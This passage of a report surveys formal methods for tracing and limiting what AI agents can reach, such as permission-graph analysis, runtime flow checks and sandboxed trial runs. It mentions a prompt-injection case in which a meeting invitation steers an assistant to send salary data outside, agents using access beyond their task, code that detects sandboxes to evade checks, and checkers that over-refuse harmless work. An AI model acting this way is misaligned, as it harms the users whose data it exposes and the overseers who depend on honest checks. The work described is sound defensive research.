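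TAC builds a graph in which permissions flow between identities, and each flow is open or closed. It copies permissions along every open flow until nothing changes. Then it checks whether the untrusted identity holds a permission that would open a closed flow. If so, it opens the flow and copies permissions again. It reports an escalation if the untrusted identity gains the permission being checked.

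Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. An attacker controls a virtual machine whose role cannot read the customer files but has permission to assume a second role that can. At first, the flow from the second role to the machine is closed, so a list of the machine's current permissions does not include the files. TAC finds that the machine can open the flow, opens it, and copies the second role's read permission to the machine.

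The method is fast because permissions in the model only accumulate. TAC never has to go back and try steps in a different order, as a model checker might have to, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the account. In the tests, TAC analysed the largest real account, which had 251 identities and 27,939 connections, within 40 seconds.

Hu and colleagues tested TAC on 533 accounts that each contained an escalation. A language model had generated 500 of them, 31 came from a public collection, and two were real configurations from a security company's customers. TAC found every escalation. Three existing tools each missed 12% to 26% of the escalations in the generated accounts and 29% to 39% in the public ones. All three missed both escalations in the real configurations, which took five or more steps.

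The comparison shows that tools with a short list of known techniques do badly on long chains. It is weaker evidence that TAC misses nothing, because the generated accounts drew on the same AWS documentation and published attacks as the templates. Both would probably miss a kind of escalation that nobody had documented. The comparison also included only two real accounts. When TAC reports an escalation, it provides a sequence of operations that the configuration permits. If it reports none, it has shown that the 219 templates offer no route from the untrusted identity to the permission in question.

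Another version of TAC works when a company will not reveal its whole configuration. It sends the company queries about individual permissions, which the company may decline to answer. With up to 100 queries per account, this version missed 27% of the escalations in the generated accounts. Any path it reports is still real, because it relies only on confirmed facts, but failing to find a path no longer proves that none exists.

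### Searching an agent's workflow

While TAC analyses the accounts that an agent might use, *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) analyses the steps of the agent's work. Developers often arrange these steps as a graph in which one node might classify an email, another draft a reply and a third wait for a person's approval. The Agentproof program extracts this graph from four common development frameworks and runs six checks on it before deployment.

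To find out whether an agent can use a sensitive tool without human approval, the program deletes every node that represents a person and searches for a path from the start to the tool. If the search finds one, the program prints it. If not, every path to that tool in the workflow graph passes through a person. This check is optional. The standard check establishes only that there is a person somewhere in the workflow, so an agent that asks for approval to book travel but deletes databases without asking would pass it.

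Xavier and colleagues also check rules about order, such as "a human review must follow every draft". A state machine tracks this rule with three states: nothing pending, waiting for a review, and violated. The program searches combinations of workflow step and machine state, and a workflow with 12 steps has at most 36 of these. If it finds no violation, no path through the graph can break the rule. It can raise false alarms, because it also searches paths that the agent may never take in practice.

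The guarantee covers the rule as the machine implements it, which may differ from what a reader would expect. The machine for this rule enters the violated state only if a second draft comes before a review, so a workflow that writes one draft, sends it without review and ends would pass. Another rule, meant to ensure that somebody approves deployments, requires the approval to come after the deployment. Both proofs would be correct, but a reviewer who read only the names of the rules would be misled.

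In a trial on 18 workflows, the program found that five had structural defects, such as an endless loop, and ten had no human step. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included defects, so these figures don't measure how common such problems are. The checks took about a tenth of a second on a 5,000-node graph. The support agent's graph, however, would end at the step that uploads files to the repository, because the runner and the publishing role are not part of the agent's workflow.

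### Forbidden flows of data

FAVA, the system by Zhang and colleagues that blocks ambiguous requests, runs while the agent works. A language model turns the task description and the log of the agent's actions into a structured list of data, actions and destinations. An ordinary program then builds a graph from the list. Data can carry labels such as "secret". A label follows the data along every link in the graph unless the data passes through a step that the policy allows to remove the label, such as a redaction tool.

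The policy lists labels and the destinations they must not reach. For each node, the solver has one variable that records whether a label is present and another that records whether the node may perform a certain action. A rule against sending secrets over the network becomes:

```
NOT (secret is present AND network sending is granted)
```

If the support agent copied the billing password into a file and attached the file to an email, the label would travel along both links, and the solver could not grant the email without breaking the rule. FAVA would block the email and show the path. Zhang and colleagues prove that any action the solver grants is consistent with every rule in the policy, given the graph it received. They state that the proof does not cover how the language model produces the graph.

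FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases and stopped 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked. But blocking was the right answer in 638 of the cases, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 80%. On the 576 tasks written in ordinary language, FAVA made 500 correct decisions, four fewer than if it had blocked everything. It allowed only three of the 72 harmless tasks. It decided the other 225 cases correctly, though in 190 of them the test data supplied the labels that identified the violation. The logical check takes about a millisecond and seems to work well when the graph is right.

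### Permissions that run out

In TAC's model, an extra permission can only increase what an identity can do. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that this fails when permissions have usage limits. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system counts each deletion against the first permission on the list that allows it. The permission for B comes first, and someone widens it to cover both files. If the agent then deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, which the original permissions allowed. It can, however, delete A again if somebody restores the file, which the original permissions did not allow.

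A program that analyses such rules has to track the order of events and what remains of each permission. Agenra does this by trying every sequence of up to *k* events, where an event is a tool call or a reviewer's approval. The developer chooses *k*, supplies a finite list of results that the tools might return, and defines which states are forbidden and which count as useful.

| Outcome of the search | Verdict |
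|---|---|
| It finds a forbidden state | A violation, with the sequence that leads to it |
| It finishes and finds useful states but no forbidden ones | Safe within the bound |
| It finishes and finds neither | Vacuous |
| It runs out of time or budget, or an error occurs | Inconclusive |
| The input includes something the analysis cannot handle | Unsupported |

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a completed search finds exactly the states reachable within *k* events in the supplied model. "Safe within the bound" therefore means that no sequence of that length or shorter reaches a forbidden state, though a longer sequence might still reach one. In the original documentation example, a search with a bound of four links would stop at the secrets store, one link short of the billing password.

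The "vacuous" verdict identifies a policy that is safe only because it prevents all useful work. Without this verdict, a policy that refuses every request would get the best possible result. Separating "inconclusive" from "safe" is just as important, because a search that ran out of time has also found no violation.

Agenra can require a person to approve a particular call. The agent can use the approval only once, and only for that exact message and recipient. If the agent edits the message, it needs a new approval. The system verifies that the approval exists and is unused, but assumes that the reviewer judged correctly.

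Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also built a check for changes to permissions, which proves that every sequence of calls that worked before a change will still work after it. They tested it on 51 changes they had written, and it approved all 21 that kept those sequences working and none of the other 30. In another test, an agent had permission to send a report once, and raising the limit to two passed the check because everything that had worked before still worked. But the agent could now also send the report a second time if a reviewer approved it, which the original task did not allow, so passing the check is not evidence that a change is safe.

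### Influence between agents

Parisel's theory of least autonomy deals with agents that affect each other without sharing permissions. Its graph has agents as nodes and links one agent to another if they have a point of contact and their permissions are far enough apart in the company's structure. A point of contact is either a resource that one agent can write and the other can read or a channel through which they can communicate. Parisel measures the distance between permissions from an organisation chart of resources and increases it for sensitive resources. The owner of the security policy chooses the minimum distance for a link.

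A search from each agent then finds all the agents it could influence, directly or through others. An agent's *effective autonomy* is everything that it and those agents are permitted to do. For *n* agents with up to *m* permissions each, calculating the distances takes at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² comparisons. For 100 agents with 50 permissions each, that is about 25 million, which a computer can do quickly.

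The model also checks for combinations of permissions that undermine an approval. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent requests a release and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads before approving the release. Each agent's permissions are modest, but the first agent can influence the second's decision. The model reports this pair, which means that the configuration deserves a review. The report does not establish that data has flowed between the agents or that one can command the other. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company with ten agents and does not test it on a real one.

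The threshold removes links, which makes an all-clear less reliable than the model's deliberately broad definition of contact suggests. Suppose one agent writes to finance records and a finance queue. A second reads that queue and writes to an engineering queue, and a third reads the engineering queue and a signing key. Each contact involves permissions within a single department. With the threshold from Parisel's example, the graph would have no links between the three agents, although the first could affect the third in two steps. His separate limit on how widely one agent's permissions may spread would not flag the second agent either. A threshold of zero would keep both links, along with every other contact between agents in the company.

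## What a reachability verdict leaves out

When a program reports that the support agent cannot reach the billing password, it has proved this only for the graph and rules that somebody gave it. Most objections to letting the program replace reviewers concern the graph and rules, and few dispute the proof.

### Links that no setting records

A graph built from permission settings can show that an agent may read a folder, but not that a file in the folder contains a password. At PocketOS, the token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026). Even a graph that showed everything the token could do would not have shown that the agent could get the token, unless somebody had also looked inside the files.

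Approving an agent's actions can create such links. When a user of Claude Code answers a prompt with "don't ask again", the program saves the approved command as a standing rule. If the command contains a password, so does the rule, and the user may later publish it with the rest of the project. Smith (2026) reports in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* that the security company Apiiro traced 2,539 secrets, including database passwords, to saved approvals in 1,994 public repositories. Any agent that can read one of those repositories can also read the secrets in it.

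Defenders of formal analysis can answer that computers are good at finding passwords in files, so a company can scan its files first and add a link for every secret it finds. FAVA, which checks actions while the agent works, also adds what it observes to its graph, so a link that was missing at deployment can appear before the agent uses it. But FAVA can do this only for actions that pass through its checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues also treat a shell command as a single kind of action, without tracking each file and connection it touches.

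Influence through text is harder to put in a graph. No setting recorded that an employee at Meta would follow an agent's advice. An analyst could link the agent to everyone who reads its posts, and those readers to everything they can do, but in a large company that would soon connect the agent to almost everything.

Text can also steer another agent. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to fetch the salary from the personnel system and then send an email. In their proposed design, a check blocks both actions because the task covered only reading the calendar and the requests came from untrusted text. This works without identifying the invitation as an attack. An analysis can likewise start from the assumption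 that any text might mislead the agent, and cover what the agent could do then.

However, the outcome depends on where the check is. A check inside the email tool has access to the outside address but not the invitation, so it cannot distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A check at the email service receives only a valid credential and an outside recipient. To block the email for the right reason, a check needs a record of where each piece of content came from, and the agent must have no way to send email that bypasses the check. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend combining several checks.

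A correct graph can also go out of date while the agent is working. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that nobody can fix the boundary of a system at design time if its agents discover tools and other agents as they run. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent may install software that gives it new abilities. They suggest tying the agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its instructions, model, memory and tools, so that any change would cancel the credentials until somebody authorised the agent again. The company could rerun the analysis at that point. The idea is still a research proposal, and one difficulty is that a harmless change of wording would alter a simple fingerprint just as a new tool would.

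### Facts taken from descriptions

A complete list of tools does not show what each tool does, so designers of these systems often have a language model supply that information. FAVA does this, and Zhang and colleagues write that its guarantee "applies strictly to the formal abstraction", not to the facts that the model extracts from ordinary language.

Their own tests show how much depends on those facts. When they removed labels such as "secret" from the graph, FAVA scored exactly the same as no protection on each of four sets of test cases. The solver still worked, but without the labels it found nothing to forbid.

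Of FAVA's 76 wrong decisions with the labels, seven allowed an action that it should have stopped. In one of these, the language model missed a software project's rules about tests and exports, so the solver could not apply them. The other 69 blocked something harmless. For example, FAVA stopped an apology that quoted an offensive remark because it treated the quotation as new abuse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they should improve fact extraction and leave the solver's rule unchanged.

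Yan tested a similar step separately from the study of approvals. Three people labelled 120 tools by what each could do, such as read, delete, send or spend. They saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and could give a tool several labels. A language model then did the same task from the same information. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

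On those 100 unseen tools, the model's labels matched the human labels for the main action on 90.0% of tools and for the full set of actions on 69.0%. For about one tool in five, the model got the main action right but missed a secondary action or added one that people had not chosen. Secondary actions can greatly affect indirect reach. If a tool mainly creates reports but also emails them, a graph without the email label would omit a path by which data can leave the company.

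Yan also simulated a rule that an agent must never perform a given type of action. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. This review could not catch mistakes the model made confidently, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The labels were also unstable. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels changed for five of them.

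The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary tools. But a proof that an agent cannot delete anything depends on correctly labeling every tool that can delete. If an agent had ten such tools and the model had an independent 14% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing at least one would be 78%.

Agreement with human labellers is also a limited measure of accuracy. The labellers did not run the tools or read their code, so a misleading description could have fooled both them and the model. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

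If somebody at a company discovers that a tool sends email and corrects its label, every later analysis will use the correction, while a reviewer who misreads the tool's description may misread it again on the next request. Developers could also declare each tool's effects instead of leaving a model to infer them. Agenra requires this, but Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues have to assume that the tools have no undeclared effects.

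### Hundreds of paths and few that matter

Here, an analysis is *sound* if it never reports "unreachable" for something that is reachable in its model. To make an "unreachable" verdict reliable in the real company too, an analyst can over-approximate by including every link that might exist, but the analysis will then list many paths that cannot occur or do no harm.

Suppose the support agent can write to six places, including the documentation repository, a ticket system and a chat channel. Each place has five readers, which may be people, programs or other agents. Each reader can access four systems, and each system holds three things the company considers sensitive. If none of these overlap, the search reports 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 paths from the agent to something sensitive.

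Suppose that 27 of the 30 readers only store or display what they receive, while the other three, including the runner, act on it. That leaves 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 paths that could occur. The company intended or does not mind 30 of these, including the path to the public website. The other six are dangerous, and one of them leads to the billing password.

A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the 360 paths would need 12 hours. If they had a 90% chance of judging each path correctly, they would catch five or six of the dangerous paths but also object to about 35 harmless ones. Only about one objection in eight would be justified, and colleagues might soon stop taking the objections seriously.

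Many of the paths share a link, though, so nobody has to review them one by one. The program could instead present 30 questions, one for each reader, about whether that reader acts on what the agent writes. Correct answers would remove 324 paths and leave 36. The questions would also go to people who might know the answers.

But each answer now determines whether 12 paths stay on the list. If the reviewer wrongly thinks that the runner only stores the help pages, the path to the billing password is removed along with 11 others, and every later search will omit them. The head of support could have made the same mistake without any analysis.

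Letting the program settle doubtful cases has its own drawbacks. Parisel's distance threshold shortens the list automatically, but it can remove a real path. FAVA blocks whatever remains ambiguous, and it allowed only 57.7% of the harmless actions across all its tests. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies rarely report how often a system refuses legitimate work. Without that figure, a company cannot tell a precise analysis from one that rejects nearly everything.

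### Access that suits one task and not another

Reachability analysis can list what an agent can reach, but somebody has to specify which outcomes are forbidden. It is appropriate for a support agent to read a customer's order history when answering a complaint about a refund but not when correcting a spelling mistake, even though the path to the records is the same in both cases.

People seldom state all the limits they have in mind. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which leaves open how much the agent may spend, which airports are acceptable, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket and who may see the traveller's identity documents. It proposes turning such requests into explicit limits on resources, operations, amounts and time, with conditions for renewal and approval. A program can enforce only the limits that somebody has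 thought to specify.

Even within one task, the same action can be right or wrong depending on what came before. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that investigates a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version, and it may direct users to the selected version, but if it does both, it must record a review in between. A list of permitted actions includes both steps, so it allows them whether or not the review took place.

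This objection holds against simple lists of permissions, but not against every formal method. Zhu and Wang's program keeps a record of earlier steps and compares each new subgoal with a structured contract for the task. In 48 test cases where the agent's plan had drifted from its task, the program prevented every forbidden outcome, and it let the agent finish all 48 matching harmless cases. A comparison program that tracked sequences of actions let 11 bad cases through, because the violations depended on details it did not track, such as whether the information behind a plan was out of date.

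These results depend on a correct contract, which Zhu and Wang require a person or a trusted service to approve. The problems they set aside include physical consequences that the model leaves out and translating a request from ordinary language. So a reviewer may read a contract instead of a list of permissions, but still has to notice when a limit is missing.

Surapani and colleagues assess how much of this work could be done mathematically. They propose seven requirements for authorising agents and consider which ones a program could verify.

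| Requirement | How far a program could verify it |
|---|---|
| Every action traces back to a responsible person | Largely, by proving that the chain of records is intact |
| Nobody can secretly alter the records | Largely, with similar methods |
| Nobody passes on more authority than they hold | Largely, because some permission systems guarantee it by design |
| An independent check examines every tool call | Largely, by model checking a finite version of the workflow |
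| Delegated authority is explicit and limited | Partly: it can confirm that limits exist, but not that they match what the person meant |
| Authority ends when the task does | Partly: it can confirm that a credential expires, but not that it expires at the right time for the task |
| Combined information stays within what the task needs | Least: it can track which sources went into a result, but not everything that the result reveals |

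This is an expert assessment, without proofs or experiments for the individual rows, but the pattern is plausible. The easier requirements concern records and authority, which a system can represent exactly, while the harder ones depend on what somebody wanted or what a reader could infer. For instance, an agent that combines a calendar with a list of medical specialists might reveal an employee's illness, although neither source states it.

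Human reviewers also face the problem of unstated purpose. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives a short proof about two situations that look identical on the screen but fall under different policies, one allowing an action and the other forbidding it. A reviewer who approves with probability *p* whenever this screen appears is right with probability *p* in the first situation and 1 − *p* in the second, which averages one half whatever *p* is. In 64 constructed pairs, a program that always gave the same answer was right in 64 of 128 cases, and one that consulted the policy was right in all 128.

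The proof applies equally to people and programs, so reviewers have an advantage only if they have information that nobody gave the program. The head of support may know that the company promised customers never to use their order histories for training examples, even if no policy mentions this. A newly hired reviewer, like the program, would not know about the promise.

### Rules that mean something else

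People who know what they want may still write a rule that means something else. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show how easily this happens with a task in which an agent may send Alice the public parts of a private report once. They describe three versions of the policy, each of which Agenra would have enforced exactly as written. The first checked that the text was public, so the agent could have sent Alice some other public text. The second required the text to come from the step that removes private fields, but an attacker could still have put unrelated text through that step and used up the single permitted release. The third closed this gap by adding a rule about where the step's input came from.

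Rules about the order of events are especially easy to misread. Engineers often write them in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how well people understand LTL. The researchers became interested after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

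Greenman and colleagues first surveyed 90 students to find promising questions. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | Students | Researchers | Students reasoning aloud |
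|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Writing was harder than reading in every group, and writing is what someone does when telling a program which outcomes to forbid. One question asked for a formula stating that a red light is on in exactly one state, though not necessarily the first. One researcher wrote:

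```
eventually (Red and after (always (not Red)))
```

This formula requires the light to be on at some point and to stay off from the next state onwards. It also allows the light to have come on many times before that point, which is easy to miss. If an analyst used the same formula for "the agent sends the report exactly once", an agent that sent it 50 times and then stopped would satisfy the rule, and a model checker would correctly report no violation.

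The most common error in writing LTL rules was leaving out "always". A plain statement in LTL applies only to the first moment, so the rule "the agent is not reading the secrets store" permits the agent to read it a moment later.

Such errors show that a company can move human mistakes from reading policies to writing properties without getting rid of them. But the error rates probably overstate the danger for simple requirements such as "the agent never reaches the billing password", which involve no complicated order of events. They are more relevant to rules about approvals and repeated actions, like the one in Agentproof that required approval after a deployment instead of before it.

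Participants also had no solver and no real system to check. A tool that displayed sequences the formula allows might have shown the researcher the light flashing twice. Some tools also perform *vacuity checks*, which warn when a rule holds only for a trivial reason. Greenman and colleagues point out that tools won't expose every misunderstanding, because the system and the rule can contain the same mistake. If the agent's developer and the rule's author both think repeated sends are acceptable as long as they eventually stop, the tool will find no conflict.

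Better modelling languages can prevent some errors. Several students wrote "after" between two statements, as in English, but in their modelling language the word applies only to the statement that follows it. The language inserted "and" between the pieces without warning and accepted a formula with the wrong meaning. After Greenman and colleagues reported this, the board responsible for the related language Alloy agreed to stop inserting "and" between pieces on the same line, so such a formula would produce an error message.

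A language model could write the rules instead. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, an access-control language from AWS. An ordinary program then checks whether the rules are grammatical, fit a declared list of actions and resources, and are consistent with one another. A rule that allows two payments could pass all these checks even if the instructions allowed only one.

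A further test is whether the instructions and the formal rules lead to the same decision in every possible situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous, and that existing systems typically rely on a language model to translate the instructions into rules, without anyone validating the translation. Surapani and colleagues warn that when the same model writes the rules and has to follow them, a malicious instruction could lead it to give itself more authority.

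One suggestion is to show the user a readable version of the proposed limits to approve, narrow or reject. The user would not need to read LTL or Cedar, but would have to notice if "send the report once" had become "send the report, then stop".

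## Dividing the work between reviewers and analysis

A command or rule can look right but do something else. One remedy is to run it somewhere harmless first and show the approver what happened. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a program that does this for coding agents. The paper's results help decide what to show a reviewer and how far a language model can take the reviewer's place.

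### Running the command first

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". This command runs instructions from a file called the Makefile. The "clean" instructions might delete only the build folder in one project but delete the source code and its version history in another. The request and the command are the same in both projects, so an approver who reads only those can't tell which project would lose its source code.

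CAPER works as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works. The container has no network connection.
2. It runs the command there and records the files it reads or changes, the connections it attempts and the text it prints. The agent does not see the output yet.
3. It condenses this recording into a short report of effects.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. Otherwise CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that it can try a safer way.

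In one test, the agent ran a script whose name suggested it checked the project's outside components. The report showed that the script had read a password file and tried to connect to three network addresses, and the model blocked it. In one set of tests, the median full recording was 62.5 kilobytes, while the report was 0.9 kilobytes.

### Harm hidden inside a tool

Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a user made an ordinary request, such as deploying a project with a supplied tool. The tool did the job but also deleted or overwrote a file the request didn't mention. The harmful step was in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool did only the job.

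With CAPER, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems and 71.6% when the agent worked without approval. CAPER also blocked only one of the 102 harmless twins. Strictness did not make up for failing to recognize what a command did. The existing system with the worst result stopped 39% of all commands but caught the harmful one in only 9% of the dangerous tasks.

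To find out what made the difference, the researchers varied what the approving model received.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0% |
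| Weaker model: conversation and command | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model: the same, with observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

The predictions came from a language model that read the command and the files it referred to. With these predictions, the approver prevented at least as much damage as it did with the observed effects, but it still refused most of the harmless twins. It could reliably tell harmful commands from their harmless twins only when it had the observed effects.

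Leaving out the conversation improved the results, perhaps because a reasonable request makes a strange effect easier to excuse. But no request in these tasks called for changing the damaged file, so the approver didn't need to know what the user wanted. In other tasks, the user might ask for the same file to be deleted.

A second set of tests used 682 tasks with more varied harms, including leaked passwords and weakened security settings. Damage fell to 6.7% with CAPER, compared with at least 14.8% for the existing systems. But the agent safely finished 48.6% of tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% without approval.

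The approver in all these tests was a language model, not a person. The results show that observed effects help an approver that processes every report, but not how people would use them. Having the reports also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the weaker model had the same reports as the stronger one and still allowed damage in a third of the dangerous tasks. Hossain and colleagues found that people, too, can approve a harm they have in front of them. In the 682-task test, CAPER blocked about one command in four. Those tasks all contained a trap, so ordinary work should produce fewer blocks, but a company that sent every blocked command to a person could still create the flood of requests it was trying to avoid.

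### Why some effects cannot be rolled back

CAPER can undo a deletion because it has a copy of the container's files, but it cannot recall records that a command has already sent to an outside server. It also cannot undo payments, sent emails or changes to a remote database.

This is why CAPER disconnects the container from the network before running anything. An attempt to send data then fails, but the report still lists the destination and the files the program had read beforehand. Some commands need a connection to work, so Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest a recording proxy, which intercepts each request and returns a placeholder answer. The command may then get further, though a placeholder can't reveal everything the real service would have caused.

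A trial run also shows only what happened that time. A script could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or delay the harm until after the trial. An attacker could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. The researchers did not test CAPER against attackers who adapt to it in these ways.

For the support agent's upload to the documentation repository, CAPER could report the changed files and the attempt to contact GitHub. It would miss the website build, because the runner would do that later on another machine. To observe the build, the company would need to run a trial on a copy of the runner, with fake secrets in place of the real ones. If the build script read the fake billing password, the report would show it.

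### Language models as readers of policies

A language model could also read the permissions directly and tell the reviewer what they allow. Vatsa and colleagues tested this separately from their user study. They had models explain 587 AWS policies in ordinary language. In a fresh session, each model then rebuilt the policy from its own explanation alone, and a solver checked whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed the same requests.

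The models explained policies fluently, but their ability to rebuild them varied widely. Most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced an equivalent policy 86% to 94% of the time. One, a Claude model, did so only 36% of the time, although its explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar. Models without this step succeeded 15% to 46% of the time. A reviewer who compared two explanations could therefore wrongly conclude that the policies allowed the same things. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a rule that should cover "project-data/*" but is rebuilt as "project-*", which allows access to every folder whose name starts with "project-".

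The models did worse when they had to say whether a policy would allow a particular request. The reasoning models were right 59% to 68% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%. Yet they could rebuild most policies, possibly because an explanation can repeat a policy's rules almost word for word, so a model can restore them without working out their combined effect. Grok 3, the best performer, dates from early 2025, and current models may do much better.

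A company that cannot specify a whole policy may still know that no agent may read the billing password, and a solver can check that one requirement whoever wrote the rules. Vatsa and colleagues overlook this case when they conclude that companies cannot rely on language models to write correct policies. They argue that if an administrator can specify the policy completely, existing tools can produce it without a language model, and if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the result against. Language models are therefore safer when used for drafting and translation, with another program checking their output, as in PolicySummarizer.

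### What to decide without a reviewer

A program can settle two kinds of request by itself. It can refuse a change that opens a path somebody has already forbidden, and it can allow a change that doesn't let the agent reach anything new. OpenShell's policy prover supports the second kind of decision.

Surapani and colleagues propose sorting actions by risk. An agent could do low-risk reading with narrow credentials and a log, the server would check medium-risk operations, and the owner would have to approve outside messages, payments, deletions, deployments and permission changes. But reviewers can't tell how risky an action is from its name. The PocketOS agent got its token by reading a file, and the support agent's edit to a help page would look like a medium-risk change to anyone who did not know that it starts a deployment. A company should sort actions by what they lead to, so it needs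 to do the reachability analysis first.

An AI reviewer can help with the requests that remain, but people may still approve what it flags, as they often did in Yan's study. Letting the model refuse is also only a partial solution. Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode misses 17% of real actions in which the agent goes too far. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on such a check alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically.

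Refusals also depend on the program that enforces them. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed permission systems and found that 11 had policies based on formal methods, but none came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. A solver can show that a policy forbids an action, but a bug in another component can still allow it.

While a person reviews one action, the agent can continue with other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding back only the steps that need the output of the action under review. This would reduce the pressure to approve quickly, but two steps can be dangerous together even if neither uses the other's output. In the earlier image example, the agent could name the deployment key in a help page under this rule while a reviewer was still considering the code change, and approving that change would then complete the leak.

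### What to show the reviewer

For consequential actions, OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, instead of only the name of a familiar service. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that tools should show whether an action is reversible and distinguish what the agent may technically do from what the user meant it to do. For example, "Write to documentation repository" could become "Can replace any page on the public website; the previous version can be restored".

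When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on the agent, a view of what it was doing, or a way to undo mistakes. The researchers propose, as a hypothesis for future work, that previews of an action's effects improve decisions and not just raise confidence.

The time-saving interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raised users' confidence most when they accepted a wrong result. Participants tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. A list of paths could also make a reviewer overconfident if they check the first two steps and trust the rest. Marking which steps come from a setting and which are someone's assumption would help, because a knowledgeable reviewer can do more about the assumptions.

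### A workable division

These results suggest giving the tracing to a program and the value judgments to people, with limits on damage as a backstop.

| Work | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| List the paths from an agent to protected resources, and prove that some do not exist in the model | Reachability analysis, repeated whenever a setting changes |
| Decide which outcomes are unacceptable | The owner of each resource, before anyone makes a request |
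| Refuse changes that open a forbidden path | An enforcement program |
| Judge the few paths that no rule settles | The owner of the resource at the end of the path |
| Limit harm that everyone has missed | Narrow access, short-lived credentials, network restrictions, backups and delays |

The case for this division is indirect because it combines results from separate experiments. People lost track of paths in networks of only 50 to 100 nodes, which a computer searches almost instantly. They did much better when a program had already combined the rules. No program can work out from the settings how much a company would mind a defaced website. If unacceptable outcomes are decided beforehand, a reviewer also does not have to hold up a colleague's project each time, though the owner can still face pressure to relax the rule.

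Giving the decision to the resource's owner settles who can block a deployment, which the five separate approvals left open. The head of support can explain why the agent needs to edit help pages, but the billing engineer knows what the billing password opens and should be able to stop a deployment that lets the agent reach it.

### The documentation repository under this division

When the head of support requests write access for the agent, the program searches the permission graph with and without the new link. The link would let the agent also reach the repository, the runner, the publishing role, the secrets store, the web host's key, the billing password and the public website. The first four are intermediate steps, so the owners need to consider only the last three.

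Nobody needs to discuss the billing password, because the billing engineer has already marked it off limits to agents. The program refuses the request and prints the path. After the company moves the password to a store that the publishing role cannot read, a new search proves that the model no longer contains the path.

The head of support and the platform engineer decide whether to accept the agent's access to the website. They now know that the agent could replace any page, not only correct the help pages, and may accept that if the company keeps the previous version.

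Deciding what to do about the web host's key is harder, because the publishing role needs it to update the website. But a build script could copy the key and send it to a stranger, who could then change the site even after the company had switched off the agent. The cloud administrator might accept this risk if the runner could connect only to the web host, or if the key expired after each build. A person can reasonably judge this, since there is one path to consider and its consequence is clear.

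The arrangement also covers later changes. If a developer wants to let the publishing role edit other roles' permissions, an analysis that includes such edits will find the new route to the billing password and reject the change, even if the developer has never heard of the support agent.

Some failures would still get through. An employee might have pasted the billing password into an old draft in the repository, which permission settings would not show. A scan might find the password. If it didn't, a database that rejects connections from the agent's systems would still keep the agent out. The agent could also publish a false refund policy. The company could restore the page within minutes, but some customers would already have relied on it. A person who reads changes to the refunds page before publication could catch the error, and would need to know the refund policy but not trace what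 the agent can reach.

The main difficulty is keeping the graph up to date when five teams control the settings. If one team stops reporting its changes, the program will keep producing proofs about an outdated version of the system.

### OpenAI's guidance on reach

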